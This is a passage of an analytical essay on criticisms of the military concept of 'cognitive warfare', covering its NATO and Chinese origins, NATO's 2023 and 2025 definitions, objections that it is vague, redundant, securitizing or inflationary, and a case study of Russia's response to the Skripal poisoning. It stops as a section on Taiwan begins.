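# Criticisms of the concept of cognitive warfare

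## What is cognitive warfare, and what do its critics object to?

Cognitive warfare is a contested military term for hostile efforts to shape how people perceive, reason, decide and act. NATO researchers have worked on the idea since about 2018, and China's armed forces have a close counterpart. Officers and analysts apply the term to fake social media accounts, efforts to confuse an enemy headquarters and, in some forecasts, devices that act directly on the brain. Critics object to the term and to what governments may do once they describe the manipulation of foreign publics as war, though few deny that states attempt such manipulation.

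### The older terms

Governments and armed forces had terms for this kind of activity long before 2018. Psychological operations, or PsyOps, are planned military messaging meant to change the attitudes and behavior of chosen foreign audiences. The US military has also called them military information support operations. One example is an air force dropping leaflets that tell enemy soldiers how to surrender safely.

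Information operations are wider than psychological operations (PsyOps). They are the coordinated military use of information-related capabilities to affect an adversary's decisions while protecting one's own. American doctrine once listed five such capabilities: electronic warfare, computer network operations, PsyOps, deception, and operational security (keeping one's own plans hidden). François du Cluzel (2020) repeats this list in an early study of cognitive warfare for NATO. Tanna Krewson and Peter Clarke, who have both drafted NATO texts in this field, give an example in Small Wars Journal's *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (2026). A force wants enemy soldiers to believe that their commanders have abandoned them. PsyOps specialists produce the leaflets and broadcasts. Information operations staff decide that the effect is worth pursuing and coordinate everything else to support it,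 including a heavy bombardment meant to make the abandonment feel real. Physical force could therefore serve a psychological aim even under the older terms.

Political warfare is broader still. George Kennan, who directed policy planning at the US State Department, defined it in 1948 as the use of all of a nation's means short of war to reach its objectives. That spring, the US government had helped Italy's Christian Democrats defeat the Communists at the polls with economic aid, threats to withhold it, radio broadcasts and secret CIA money. This history is a problem for anyone who calls cognitive warfare new because it reaches civilians or goes on in peacetime.

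### How the term reached NATO

Sources disagree about who coined the term "cognitive warfare". *Defining Cognitive Warfare*, a systematic literature review, traces it to a 1996 publication. Bazalgette and Janin (2025), in *Cognitive warfare*, credit Vincent Stewart, who headed the US Defense Intelligence Agency, with using it first in 2017, without defining it. The 1996 publication shows that Stewart was not the first, but this matters little because 94% of the scholarship in the review has appeared since 2021.

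The idea of a cognitive domain, an arena of military operations in human thinking comparable to land, sea or air, has a clearer history. It passed from the United States to China before it reached NATO. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2019), in *Cognitive Domain Operations*, finds it in a 2001 US Department of Defense report, which set a cognitive domain beside the physical and information domains. Writers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had taken it up by 2005, at first using it only for how commanders think and decide in wartime. Between 2013 and 2016 they focused on defense, because they believed that the United States had used social media to stir up revolutions against authoritarian governments and could do the same to China. From about 2016 they also wrote about influencing enemy populations in peacetime.

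The PLA calls this cognitive domain operations. Its goal is "mind superiority", or shaping and even controlling how an enemy thinks and decides. Zeng Huafeng, a leading PLA theorist, proposed four tactics: manipulating perception through propaganda, cutting people off from their historical memory, changing the ideology of elites, and taking apart the symbols of national identity. Beauchamp-Mustafaga classifies all of this as psychological warfare, which the PLA treats as part of information operations. The PLA's ambitions also exceed its practice. An analyst in War on the Rocks who read military-theory essays in the PLA's newspaper from 2023 and 2024 found cognitive operations discussed mainly as mass persuasion, while the direct manipulation of senior decision-makers was still largely theoretical.

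Du Cluzel, a French officer, brought these ideas together in a 2020 study for the Innovation Hub of Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command in Norfolk, Virginia, that develops the alliance's future concepts. In his account, information warfare tries to control the flow of information, while cognitive warfare attacks how people think rather than what they think. He also distinguished it from propaganda, which audiences used to receive passively, because people now spread the material themselves and supply the data that others use to target them. Anyone who uses modern information technology is a potential target, he argued, and the conflict may never end because nobody can sign a peace treaty for it. He described at length the threat from China's pursuit of mind superiority, an idea that originated in the United States, and urged NATO to declare a "human domain" alongside land, sea,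 air, space and cyberspace.

Some later writers overstate this study's authority. *Defining Cognitive Warfare* dates the formal adoption of the term in NATO doctrine to 2020, but the study carried a notice that its views were not those of the command or of any member state. NATO has not declared the new domain either, as its Chief Scientist acknowledges in NATO's 2025 research report *Cognitive Warfare*. Work on an official concept began only in 2021. In The Three Swords' *Cognitive Warfare* (2023), Cornelis van der Klaauw, a Dutch naval officer at a NATO training center, wrote that an exploratory version was due in 2023 and that NATO's Military Committee was due to approve the final one in 2024. The exploratory version came out on time, but in July 2024 the command was still writing the final one with contributions from more than 20 member states, according to its announcement, *Allied Command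 Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* (2024). The finished text is dated 2025, and in September 2026 Krewson and Clarke called it recently approved.

### NATO's definitions of 2023 and 2025

NATO changed its definition between the exploratory concept and the approved one. The table breaks both into their parts.

| | 2023 exploratory concept | 2025 approved concept |
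|---|---|---|
| What cognitive warfare is | "activities" | "the fight for cognitive superiority" |
| What the participants do | influence, protect or disrupt the cognition of individuals and groups, in step with other instruments of power | contest the fight through deliberate, coordinated activities, both military and non-military |
| What they want | changed attitudes and behavior, and so an advantage over an adversary | a cognitive advantage, which they try to gain, keep and protect |
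| When it happens | not specified | at any point from peacetime competition to war |

The "instruments of power" in the 2023 text are the state's diplomatic, informational and economic tools, along with its armed forces.

The largest change between the 2023 and 2025 definitions is that cognitive warfare went from something a state could carry out, like an air raid, to something it can only take part in. Krewson, whom NATO's own journal bills as the architect of the concept, calls it "the fight itself" in *The Brain Is Both the Target and the Weapon* (2025). The wording was deliberate, because supporters were tired of hearing that cognitive warfare was just propaganda. Under the new definition, propaganda, PsyOps and information operations are instruments used within the fight. Krewson and Clarke compare them to a torpedo, which is used in submarine warfare but is not a synonym for it.

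On this account, an action's purpose determines whether it counts as cognitive warfare. Suppose a commander destroys a bridge to cut a supply route, and the people living nearby conclude that their government cannot protect them. That conclusion is a by-product. If the commander chose the bridge because people would draw that conclusion, the same strike counts as cognitive warfare, even though it would look no different to an onlooker.

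The new definition also replaces attitudes and behavior, which an outsider could hope to measure, with "cognitive superiority." NATO had used that phrase since its long-range military plan of 2021, the Warfighting Capstone Concept. In the NATO Chief Scientist's summary of the plan, it means understanding the operating environment and potential adversaries well enough for commanders to anticipate, think, decide and act. This sounds more like good intelligence and staff work than like swaying a foreign electorate. The 2025 definition doesn't make clear whether NATO means one of these or both.

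The older sense, in which cognitive warfare is something people do, survives in NATO's own usage. A blog post, *Cognitive Warfare Is Something You Do*, rejects the phrase "the fight itself" and points to the word "activities" in the 2023 text. NATO has since replaced that text, but the new one still describes the contest as made up of activities. In May 2023, NATO Allied Command Transformation's web page *Cognitive Warfare* (2023) opened with the exploratory definition. The command has since put the new definition at the top and left the rest unchanged, including a sentence in which cognitive warfare "focuses on attacking and degrading rationality". Krewson insists on "the fight itself", but a few lines later in the same article he describes cognitive warfare as the deliberate targeting of human and machine cognition.

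### Why militaries wanted the term

The Chief Scientist quotes Sun Tzu on confusing the enemy and does not claim that manipulating an enemy's mind is new. The argument for a separate term is that technology has changed how many people a hostile state can reach and how precisely it can reach them.

That case begins with social media, which gives a foreign government a direct route to large parts of a population, whereas older deception was aimed mainly at armed forces. Social media users also pass the material on to one another. Personal data lets the government choose whom to reach and with what message. The NATO Chief Scientist discusses this only briefly, under the heading of big data, but du Cluzel cites Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that combined personal data with machine learning to profile individual voters and target advertisements at them. Krewson goes further, imagining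 an adversary who reads a person's stress level from a smartwatch and delivers a message when that person is least able to resist it, but presents this as a forecast.

Artificial intelligence enters the argument both as a means of producing deepfakes and other deceptive material and as a target, because an adversary can mislead a commander by deceiving the software he or she uses to interpret a battlefield. Neuroscience is the most speculative part. Du Cluzel wrote of a growing arsenal of "neuro-weapons", and van der Klaauw suggested that Havana syndrome, a cluster of unexplained symptoms among American officials abroad, might be an example, while conceding that nobody had proved it. The Chief Scientist is more careful, and treats the brain sciences mostly as a field that NATO needs to research and monitor over the coming decades.

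The NATO Chief Scientist then lists how cognitive warfare differs from the older operations. It may use any means. It need not aim at a specific audience or objective, and those who wage it need not know how behavior will change. It is not a task for the military alone, and its purpose is often to create chaos below the threshold of armed conflict. Much of this list names things that cognitive warfare does not require. NATO's definition of PsyOps does require approved audiences and planned objectives, so the two do differ, but the difference makes the new concept broader rather than more exact.

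There was also an organizational motive. Du Cluzel wrote that declaring a new domain would raise awareness among member states, some of which had not noticed the problem. A recognized term also helps attract staff, money and research. Since NATO's science board made cognitive warfare a research priority in 2022, the alliance has set up 20 research activities with more than 200 experts from 26 countries. Krewson and Clarke now want a dedicated career field and standing authority to act in peacetime. None of this counts against the concept, since any real threat would also need people and budgets.

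### Four objections

Critics make four complaints:

- The concept is vague: its definitions do not let two informed people agree on whether a given event is a case of cognitive warfare.
- It is redundant: psychological operations, information operations and political warfare already cover whatever it describes.
- It is securitizing: to call influence "warfare" is to present civilian opinion and everyday politics as matters of survival, and so to invite exceptional measures.
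- It is inflationary: those who use it credit influence campaigns with more power than the evidence supports.

The third complaint clearly applies to *The Battle for Minds* (2025) by Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads Allied Command Transformation. Vandier wrote that every news cycle and every public debate had become "a potential battleground".

The concept can fail on some of these complaints and survive others, though people often treat them as one. If NATO defined cognitive warfare as planned messaging to chosen foreign audiences, the term would be clear but redundant. A loose term for messages timed to a stranger's heartbeat would be vague, but it would refer to something that Kennan's generation had no word for. Securitization and inflation are also separate complaints. If foreign influence campaigns could swing elections, the complaint about inflation would fail, but it would still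 be an open question whether soldiers should help guard what voters believe. A general could also greatly exaggerate how far deception can paralyze an enemy headquarters without saying anything about civilians.

Some writers accept some of these criticisms and reject others. Krewson and Clarke reject the charge of redundancy outright, but admit that the empirical record of influence operations is thin. They also want civilian institutions to lead the defense of public opinion at home, because they think a military that polices its own population's beliefs has already abandoned democratic values. Small Wars Journal's *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (2025) grants that no accepted definition exists and doubts whether du Cluzel's distinction between cognitive warfare and psychological operations is valid or useful. But it denies that the term over-militarizes the problem, because China and Russia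 target military commanders as well as voters.

Each complaint also needs its own kind of evidence. A better definition, which the US Congress has demanded, could fix the vagueness without resolving the other three complaints. Judging whether the concept is redundant requires comparing it with existing doctrine. The third complaint draws on securitization theory, the study of how describing something as an existential threat persuades people to accept exceptional measures, and depends partly on values, which measurement cannot settle. Only the fourth depends mainly on how much campaigns influence people, and experiments on AI persuasion have begun to provide data on this.

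## Is the concept too vague, and does it add anything to psychological operations?

In July 2025, the Senate Armed Services Committee complained that officials kept confusing cognitive warfare with information warfare, information operations, cyberwarfare and influence operations, according to a Washington Times story reposted by the blog Station HYPO. In its report on the 2026 defense authorization bill, the committee told the defense secretary to define the term by March 31, 2026, relate it to existing doctrine such as psychological operations (PsyOps), and say which organizations were responsible for it. It also asked for an assessment of "narrative intelligence", the study of how stories form and spread abroad.

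It is unclear whether this requirement became law. The newspaper noted that it would apply only if the final legislation kept it. Congress then passed a compromise text in a different bill, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Writers on the subject generally say the requirement is in the act itself, but one such article, in Small Wars Journal (2026), cites the committee's report. A committee report does not bind the Pentagon as a statute does, so officials may have ignored a request rather than broken the law.

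The deadline passed without a public definition, and Robert Green, an independent security researcher, wrote in Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (2026) that there was still none in September. Yet three days after the deadline, The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office was launching an initiative to wage cognitive warfare. An official at the office described the goal as disrupting an adversary's thinking and influencing what people perceive and do, which would also describe most military deception.

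### NATO's concept against eight criteria

In 2024, researchers at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg tested NATO's 2023 exploratory concept of cognitive warfare against eight criteria that the political scientist John Gerring proposed for judging concepts. They compared it mainly with hybrid warfare, the coordinated use of military and non-military instruments, often below the threshold of open war.

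| Criterion | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Do the parts fit together and set the concept apart from its neighbors? | They fit together well, but many apply equally to hybrid warfare |
| Operationalization | Can researchers tell its cases from other cases? | Only with difficulty: the concept looks to the future, and many of the tactics are covert |
| Validity | Does it capture what it should? | Hard to establish, since present cases mostly fall under other concepts |
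| Field utility | Is it more useful than similar concepts? | Not yet, though new technology may change this |
| Resonance | Does the term make sense to its audiences? | Yes within NATO; "warfare" is a harder sell among civilians |
| Contextual range | Does it work across languages and settings? | It translates well but partly overlaps with Russian and Chinese concepts |
| Parsimony | Is it concise? | The term is, but its list of attributes is too long |
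| Analytic utility | Does it help research? | It is promising for emerging threats and impractical for present ones |

The long list of attributes causes several of these problems. NATO's text lists three groups of means, ranging from bombs and newspapers through social media to "neuroweapons". It also lists five intended effects: disrupting decisions, dividing society, exploiting identity, exploiting narratives and weakening the will to fight. The researchers understood the concept to require several of these means at once, and concluded that this made it too strict for empirical work. But if one means and one effect were enough, a newspaper article written to divide a society would count as cognitive warfare. That would be conceptual stretching, or widening a concept until it no longer distinguishes anything.

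The researchers propose a narrower definition with three necessary conditions. Somebody must be trying to change how an adversary's population or leaders think, as part of a hostile contest for power, and using technology to enable or amplify the attempt. Researchers would then choose indicators for each condition and decide how much evidence was enough. This definition is much easier to apply, but the technology condition is weak. The American radio broadcasts to Italian voters in 1948 also used technology. The definition might exclude them because it requires a mix of traditional and emerging technologies, but radio was once an emerging technology. The researchers also suggest treating cognitive warfare as one tactic within hybrid warfare. That would remove much of the overlap, but cognitive warfare would no longer be a separate kind of warfare.

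NATO's 2025 definition is shorter but probably harder to apply, because it depends on an action's purpose, which is the hardest thing for outsiders to see in a covert campaign.

### Weapon, target and terrain

In 2026, a strategic studies scholar at the Royal Danish Defence College objected that NATO's texts on cognitive warfare treat the human mind as the means an actor uses, the place where the actor uses them, and the effect that follows. Strategists normally keep these three separate. Allied Command Transformation, for example, calls the brain both target and weapon, and also describes cognition as an environment in which forces compete.

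In his view, it makes sense only to call the mind a target. Nobody can move through another person's mind as a ship moves through the sea. A foreign government can only put out words, images or explosions and hope that people react as it wishes. Calling the mind a weapon or a terrain suggests much more control than that, which encourages commanders to expect too much from a campaign.

Defenders could answer, as du Cluzel argued, that a person who passes a false story on to friends becomes part of the means of cognitive warfare. Krewson also calls the brain a "conduit". This is a fair description of how rumors spread, but it shows only that people carry messages. A government that starts a rumor usually cannot control it afterwards.

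The same scholar argues that writers on cognitive warfare neglect emotion and therefore cannot explain how changing what people think changes what they do. He draws on affective science, the study of emotions and moods. Researchers in this field hold that emotions supply much of the motivation to act and that different emotions motivate different actions. Fear makes people pessimistic, encourages them to think harder about the threat and leads them to seek safety. Anger makes people look for somebody to blame, feel more optimistic about risks and think less deeply. If a foreign campaign convinces a city's residents that their government cannot protect them, the frightened ones may leave or stay indoors, while the angry ones may march on the town hall. Both groups hold the same belief, so a theory that covers only beliefs cannot predict which response the government will face.

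This matters for defense because NATO cannot answer every piece of hostile propaganda and needs to know which pieces are likely to make people do something harmful. The mental process an adversary is trying to affect also matters, since attention can shift in seconds while beliefs may take years to form. The scholar would drop the term altogether and speak of fear-based, anger-based or hatred-based subversion. Subversion here means creating or deepening conflicts inside another society to weaken it.

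The charge that the concept neglects emotion is partly overstated. NATO's 2023 concept refers to attacks on emotions, and Krewson's article is largely about emotional manipulation. But both mostly treat emotion as a single weakness that makes people easy to fool. They don't distinguish fear from anger, and they barely discuss emotions that hold a society together, such as the national pride that has helped sustain Ukrainian resistance.

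### Political warfare under another name?

The best-known exchange about redundancy is between two Americans who both think the US government neglects the problem. Frank Hoffman, a retired defense official, defended the term "cognitive warfare" with reservations in Small Wars Journal in November 2025. He prefers "cognitive" to "information" or "influence" because it identifies the target and the desired effect. He also prefers it to "psychological" because cognition is a narrower part of the broad field of psychology. He is less fond of "warfare", but he rejects "subversion" because it does not normally cover attempts to confuse military commanders in wartime.

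Armstrong (2025), in *Cognitive Warfare Fails the Cognitive Test*, replies that the term merely restates political warfare and leaves out its purpose. Matt Armstrong is a historian of early Cold War political warfare and a former governor of the board that oversaw US international broadcasting. In Hoffman's starting definition, an actor seeks an advantage in the cognitive domain "or" political, military and informational outcomes. Armstrong questions the "or", asking why anybody would want an advantage in what people perceive except to achieve something with it.

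Armstrong illustrates this in the original version of his reply with the example of a bombmaker whom coalition forces caught in Kandahar. When asked why he made bombs, the man said he was saving money to move his family to the United States. Armstrong writes that the Americans had won the man's heart but failed to affect his will to act.

Armstrong also doubts that the technology requires a new term. In 1898 the president of Harvard warned that the telegraph, the telephone and twice-daily newspapers had made the American public more "inflammable". Armstrong calls the preference for "cognitive" over "psychological" "a distinction without a difference".

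Armstrong's point about purpose is sound, but Hoffman had already addressed it. Later in the same article, Hoffman offers a revised definition, in which the actor seeks both an advantage in the information environment and designated political objectives. Armstrong quotes only the earlier definition. The revised one also covers efforts to improve the thinking of one's own leaders and public, an idea Hoffman had found in Chinese military writing.

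The charge of redundancy is stronger, except that no older term covers both influencing voters and deceiving generals. Kennan's political warfare stops short of war, so it excludes deceiving an enemy headquarters during a battle, which PsyOps, military deception and information operations already cover. But it isn't obvious that one term should cover both. Armstrong's argument is also not fully consistent, because he describes cognitive warfare both as identical to political warfare and as a narrower idea that reduces it to messages. If it is narrower, it could still be a useful name for one part of political warfare.

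### What a new name leaves unsolved

Cole Livieratos, a US Army officer who wrote the Army's concept for gaining an information advantage by 2030, considers the argument about whether cognitive warfare is new a distraction. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?* (2026), he argues that relabeling old ideas lets the military avoid asking why earlier influence programs failed. He identifies four reasons for the failures.

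One problem is that the effects of influence are hard to measure. Companies struggle to learn which of their advertisements work, and armed forces have far less access to their audience. Even an observer inside an enemy headquarters could not tell whether a commander hesitated because of a deceptive message, a quarrel among the staff or bad weather. Influence therefore looks less effective than weapons, whose effects a general can count.

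Public norms are another factor. In a CBS News poll from February 2002, 74% of Americans disapproved of the government using disinformation or false stories. In other polls from the period, 53% opposed torturing suspected terrorists, and only 24% disapproved of attacks on terrorists that were likely to kill civilians. That same winter, the Pentagon closed a new influence office because of one unproven allegation that it would plant false stories abroad.

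These two problems make the programs politically easy to cut, because no one can prove their worth and voters dislike them. Between 2009 and 2015, Congress reduced the military's information operations budget by 74%, while overall operational spending rose. A congressional staff member compared the programs to "weak gazelles". The last problem is that the military has no central body to develop these activities or defend their budgets, partly because officers cannot agree on what the activities are.

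Livieratos shows that changing the name removes none of the four obstacles. He does not think the concept of cognitive warfare is wrong, and his argument does not prove it redundant, because a wholly new form of conflict could face the same obstacles. The problem of norms is narrower than the others, since it applies to deception but not to the open, attributable disclosures that Krewson and Clarke recommend.

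Congress may soon relabel PsyOps in this way. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 ISO EN BLOC 1*, Representative Trent Kelly proposed an amendment in 2026 to a list of special operations activities that would replace "Military information support operations", the official name for PsyOps, with "Psychological and Cognitive Warfare". The term "cognitive warfare" would then partly rename PsyOps, although NATO's authors insist that it does not.

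### Four attempts to say what is new

Du Cluzel's claim that cognitive warfare targets how people think, not what they think, needs a mechanism. Jeremiah Lumbaca, a retired Green Beret who teaches irregular warfare for the Pentagon, proposes one in *What Teaching Cognitive Warfare Taught Me About Cognitive Warfare* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Repeated activity strengthens some connections in the brain and weakens others, so Lumbaca argues that long exposure to material chosen by algorithms may change how people evaluate evidence as well as which conclusions they reach.

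He acknowledges that little evidence supports this. The clinical research did not involve military adversaries, and nobody has tested the idea in the field. When he presented his proposals for profiling enemy commanders, experienced PsyOps officers told him that they had been doing versions of this for decades, though less precisely and without AI. The attacker also could not control the result, since an overloaded commander might freeze, hand the decision to somebody else or escalate.

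The line between what people think and how they think is also hard to draw. A PsyOps unit in 1950 could have tried to convince people that all news sources lie. Anyone it convinced would have acquired a new belief, and that belief would have changed how they judged everything else.

Krewson's distinction between the tools and the fight shows that PsyOps and cognitive warfare are not synonyms, but it is less effective against Armstrong, because political warfare also names a contest with many tools. Krewson and Clarke also concede in Small Wars Journal that information operations staff already have doctrinal responsibility for coordinating cognitive effects across everything a force does. They want that authority made clearer and consider the name out of date. NATO therefore already has the function, and part of the disagreement is about what to call it. Their comparison with submarine warfare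 does not help much either, because cognitive warfare has no instrument of its own, like the submarine, by which to recognize it.

Green thinks that most definitions of cognitive warfare state its goal but don't explain how it works. He thinks the new element is the use of personal data to profile people, which lets an attacker tailor a message to each individual instead of broadcasting the same one. He therefore treats large data thefts, such as the Chinese breaches of the US Office of Personnel Management and the credit agency Equifax, as preparation for cognitive warfare. He recommends data security rules and stronger encryption as defenses.

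Green's definition is clearer than NATO's, and it names something that Kennan's generation could not do on this scale. But it excludes much of what others call cognitive warfare, including mass broadcasts, the bombing of bridges and anything above the threshold of armed conflict. It also includes, as part of the definition, the empirical claim that profiling gives influence an accuracy that mass propaganda could never achieve. Experiments are needed to test whether personal data makes messages much more persuasive.

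In *Cognitive Warfare*, Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026) try to make the concept measurable. They start from the OODA loop, an American model in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. They define cognitive warfare as a continuing contest in which each side tries to disrupt the other's loop and protect its own. They separate acute effects, which appear within minutes or days, from chronic effects, such as a loss of trust over years. They would measure how long decisions take, how often they are wrong, and how well people's trust matches the reliability of their sources, rather than count views or shares.

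These are better measures of success than clicks. They could work in a war game, where one team of officers receives deceptive messages and a similar team does not. Livieratos objects that a real war has no second team for comparison. The case study in the article is hypothetical. The measures also wouldn't distinguish cognitive warfare from other attacks, because jamming a headquarters' radios or bombing it also slows its decisions.

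### The Salisbury poisoning under each label

Russia's response to the Skripal poisoning shows how much these differences matter. In March 2018, attackers used the nerve agent Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia. Russian officials and media answered with dozens of incompatible stories, including claims that the poison came from the British laboratory at Porton Down, that the British had staged the attack, and that the Skripals had poisoned themselves. Krewson and Clarke argue that the Kremlin wanted people to conclude that nobody could know the truth, and did not need anybody to believe a particular story.

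| Label | Does the campaign fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PsyOps | Partly | The stories aimed to change foreign attitudes, but diplomats and state media spread many of them, and PsyOps are military |
| Information operations | Partly | Doubt could delay a response by Britain's allies, but the term covers only what armed forces coordinate |
| Political warfare | Yes | The Russian state used means short of war to protect its interests |
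| Subversion | Partly | The stories could turn Britons against their government, but their main use was to deflect blame |
| Cognitive warfare (NATO, 2025) | Yes | The purpose was to gain an advantage by affecting how people judged the evidence |
| Cognitive warfare (the Hamburg definition) | Probably | It depends on whether spreading stories online counts as using emerging technology |
| Cognitive warfare (Green) | No | The stories went out to everybody, with no known profiling of individuals |

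The term "political warfare" already covers the whole campaign. "Cognitive warfare" adds the suggestion that the stories were meant to wear down people's confidence in finding out the truth. That is useful to a government deciding how to respond, because refuting each story could make the matter look even more disputed. Krewson and Clarke credit Britain with publishing intelligence instead, and almost 30 countries expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats and intelligence officers. After the murder of Alexander Litvinenko in London in 2006, Britain took nearly a decade to release what it knew, and the international response was muted. Kennan could have drawn the same lesson using the concept of political warfare.

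The poisoning is harder to classify. NATO's 2025 definition covers it if the Kremlin mainly wanted to frighten other defectors, but not if it mainly wanted Skripal dead, and outsiders have no reliable way to tell which it was. Even where the purpose is fairly clear, as with the stories, an analyst using NATO's definition and one using Green's could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether Britain had faced cognitive warfare.

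## Does the concept turn civilians and ordinary politics into a battlefield?

A definition precise enough to settle the Salisbury case would still not settle whether governments should describe foreign influence as warfare. Critics who object to this label often rely on securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). The three scholars treated declaring an existential threat as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action as well as describing something. They compared it to placing a bet or naming a ship, in a passage quoted in E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*.

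### From a declared threat to exceptional measures

Securitization starts when somebody, usually a person in authority, declares an urgent threat to the survival of something, such as the nation or its constitution. Until an audience accepts the claim, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move", as Léonard and Kaunert explain in *Reconceptualizing the audience in securitization theory*. Finally, the government does something that normal rules would not allow. Securitization "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game", in a phrase quoted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025).

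A minister who announces that a foreign-owned television station endangers the nation is making a securitizing move. The move succeeds if parliament believes the minister and lets the government close the station without going to court.

| Step | Cognitive warfare at NATO | Is there evidence for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody declares a threat | Senior officers such as Admiral Vandier, and the staff who wrote the concept | Yes |
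| Something may not survive | Democratic societies, the alliance's unity and its will to fight | Partly: harm to these is not always a threat to their survival |
| An audience accepts the claim | Member governments, parliaments and voters | Partly: the alliance approved the concept, but voters' acceptance is not shown |
| Exceptional measures follow | Research, training and planning | No: these are ordinary activities for an alliance |

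By the 1998 standard, NATO's officers have made a securitizing move that has not fully succeeded. Buzan and Wæver's 2003 definition, quoted in Stritzel (2007), is easier to meet because it requires only that the shared sense of threat "enable a call for urgent and exceptional measures". Krewson and Clarke's request for standing authority to act in peacetime might count as such a call.

The older standard, which counts securitization as successful only when extraordinary measures follow, may also miss the most likely danger. Floyd's *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures* points out that many security policies are not exceptional. A parliament could widen surveillance of social media through an ordinary law, after a normal debate, without breaking any rules.

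Governments can treat influence as a security threat without using the word "warfare". A Canadian public inquiry described disinformation as an existential threat to the country's democracy, according to DFRLab's *An existential threat* (2025).

### Does war require violence?

The strategic studies scholar at the Royal Danish Defence College who faulted NATO for treating the mind as weapon, target and terrain also objects to the word "warfare". He follows the tradition of the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz, in which a conflict becomes a war only when both sides use violence or are resolved to use it, and warfare is the conduct of war. On this view, propaganda can be part of a war already under way, but a contest of propaganda alone is not warfare.

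Supporters of a wider meaning of war argue that non-violent means can achieve the same political results as violent ones. One critic replies that this may be true in general but is false in important cases, since Ukraine's government could not have survived the Russian invasion of 2022 without fighting. He adds that organized violence works faster and gives the user more control. Another argument for the wider meaning is that Russia and China already define war broadly, so NATO should too. He answers that a good strategy usually exploits differences from the enemy instead of copying it, and that Russia planned its invasion around a broad concept of war and performed badly at first. Some writers would instead redefine violence by its consequences, so that a harmful message counts as violent. He objects that gossip would then count as violence too.

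The reply about consequences is convincing, since almost anything people do to one another can cause harm. The Russian example is weak because the army's poor start had many causes, and its theorists' definition of war was at most one of them. His argument also applies to only part of the concept, because he sets aside the literature on military command. Deceiving a headquarters during a battle is warfare by his own definition.

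He thinks the dispute over the definition matters because, by treating propaganda as war, NATO may misjudge which threats are most important and respond disproportionately. He also notes, without developing the point, that militarizing cognition could turn every attempt to influence what people think into warfare, and so undermine freedom of expression.

### Is "subversion" a safer word?

His alternative, fear-based or anger-based subversion, is meant to reduce this social risk along with the analytical problems. The term doesn't imply that soldiers should take charge, but governments have long accused dissenters of subversion. The US House of Representatives set up a committee in 1938 to investigate "subversive" propaganda, and over the following decades the committee questioned screenwriters, teachers and union organizers about their politics. In 2009 a Chinese court sentenced the writer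 Liu Xiaobo to 11 years in prison for "inciting subversion of state power" after he helped write a manifesto for democratic reform.

As a remedy, he suggests that governments monitor the emotions of their own societies through surveys and social media analysis, suppress the emotions that divide people and cultivate those that unite them. But democracies need some divisive emotions, such as anger at a corrupt minister. A state that followed this advice could interfere more deeply in public life than NATO has proposed to do.

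Authoritarian governments can use either term. Oiso (2025), a Japanese air force officer's study of Chinese threat perceptions, finds that China regards "color revolutions", its term for popular uprisings that it blames on the West, as part of the cognitive warfare waged against it. Citizens who demand elections then look like instruments of a foreign attack. A rule that officials must first produce evidence of a foreign actor would protect these citizens, whichever term officials use.

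### Populism as a possible sign of attack

Wæver warned in 1995 that a wider idea of security could keep expanding until it covered the whole social and political agenda. One passage in NATO's 2023 exploratory concept comes close to this. According to the Hamburg researchers who tested the text against Gerring's criteria, the passage describes a surge in anti-establishment populism across many member states as a sign of discontent with economic, social and cultural conditions. It adds that growing support for populist ideologies may, in some instances, also show that hostile cognitive attacks have succeeded.

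An election result does not show why people voted as they did. Suppose a factory closes, an anti-establishment party doubles its support in the town, and a foreign government has meanwhile run a thousand fake accounts praising that party. The result cannot show how many votes the accounts won, if any. NATO's list of conditions that make a society vulnerable does not help either, because it includes polarized groups, low social trust, negative emotional experiences and deeply ingrained worldviews, which are also common where people have good reasons to be angry. Those who developed the concept acknowledged that hostile campaigns blur the line between genuine debate and foreign exploitation of it.

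The passage is also lopsided, because a surge in populism would not reveal that a foreign state had secretly helped an established party stay in office.

In fairness to NATO, the claim is hedged, and the authors named the means: espionage, hacking, disinformation and the covert funding of political movements. Investigators can look for a bank transfer or a hacked server without asking whether a party's voters are sincere. The authors also accepted that NATO's military has no direct mandate over the conditions that make whole societies vulnerable. The passage would be much less troubling if they had treated only the covert acts as evidence, and not a movement's popularity.

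### The objection from the Red Cross

In February 2026, Pierrick Devidal, a policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, argued on legal and humanitarian grounds that the concept gives armed forces a role in situations short of armed conflict and openly counts civilians among the people they may target. This makes it harder to tell war from peace, civilians from soldiers, and lawful targets from unlawful ones.

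He insists that the law itself remains clear. International humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict, protects civilians and limits how armies may fight. It does not forbid deceiving an enemy, as long as the deception follows its rules. Human rights law applies in both peace and war, and protects privacy, self-determination and freedom of thought. Cognition is not really a new domain of warfare, so existing law still applies to it, and calling voters a target in a planning document does not make them a lawful target for attack.

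Devidal takes the threat seriously, including brain-computer interfaces and similar technologies, though he allows that some military claims may be exaggerated. In one of his examples, an attacker spreads false reports of an imminent strike on a crowd and then uses a sound cannon to set off a panic. He also rejects the hope that cognitive warfare will save lives by replacing battles, because people said the same about cyberwarfare and drones, yet cities are still being destroyed.

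His objection therefore does not depend on the threat being exaggerated. If anything, it becomes more urgent as the technology improves. *Bringing Galtung into critical neuroscience*, an essay by a psychologist, assumes instead that talk of "mind control" greatly exaggerates what neurotechnology can do, but it raises a similar worry. The psychologist argues that once suspicion and dehumanizing language become normal, they may outlast the conflict and spread to other groups.

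### The label in Taiwan's party politics

Taiwan is the best place to test these fears, because it faces a constant campaign from China, which claims the island, and its politicians use the term freely. The governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) wants to keep its distance from Beijing, while the main opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), favors closer ties.

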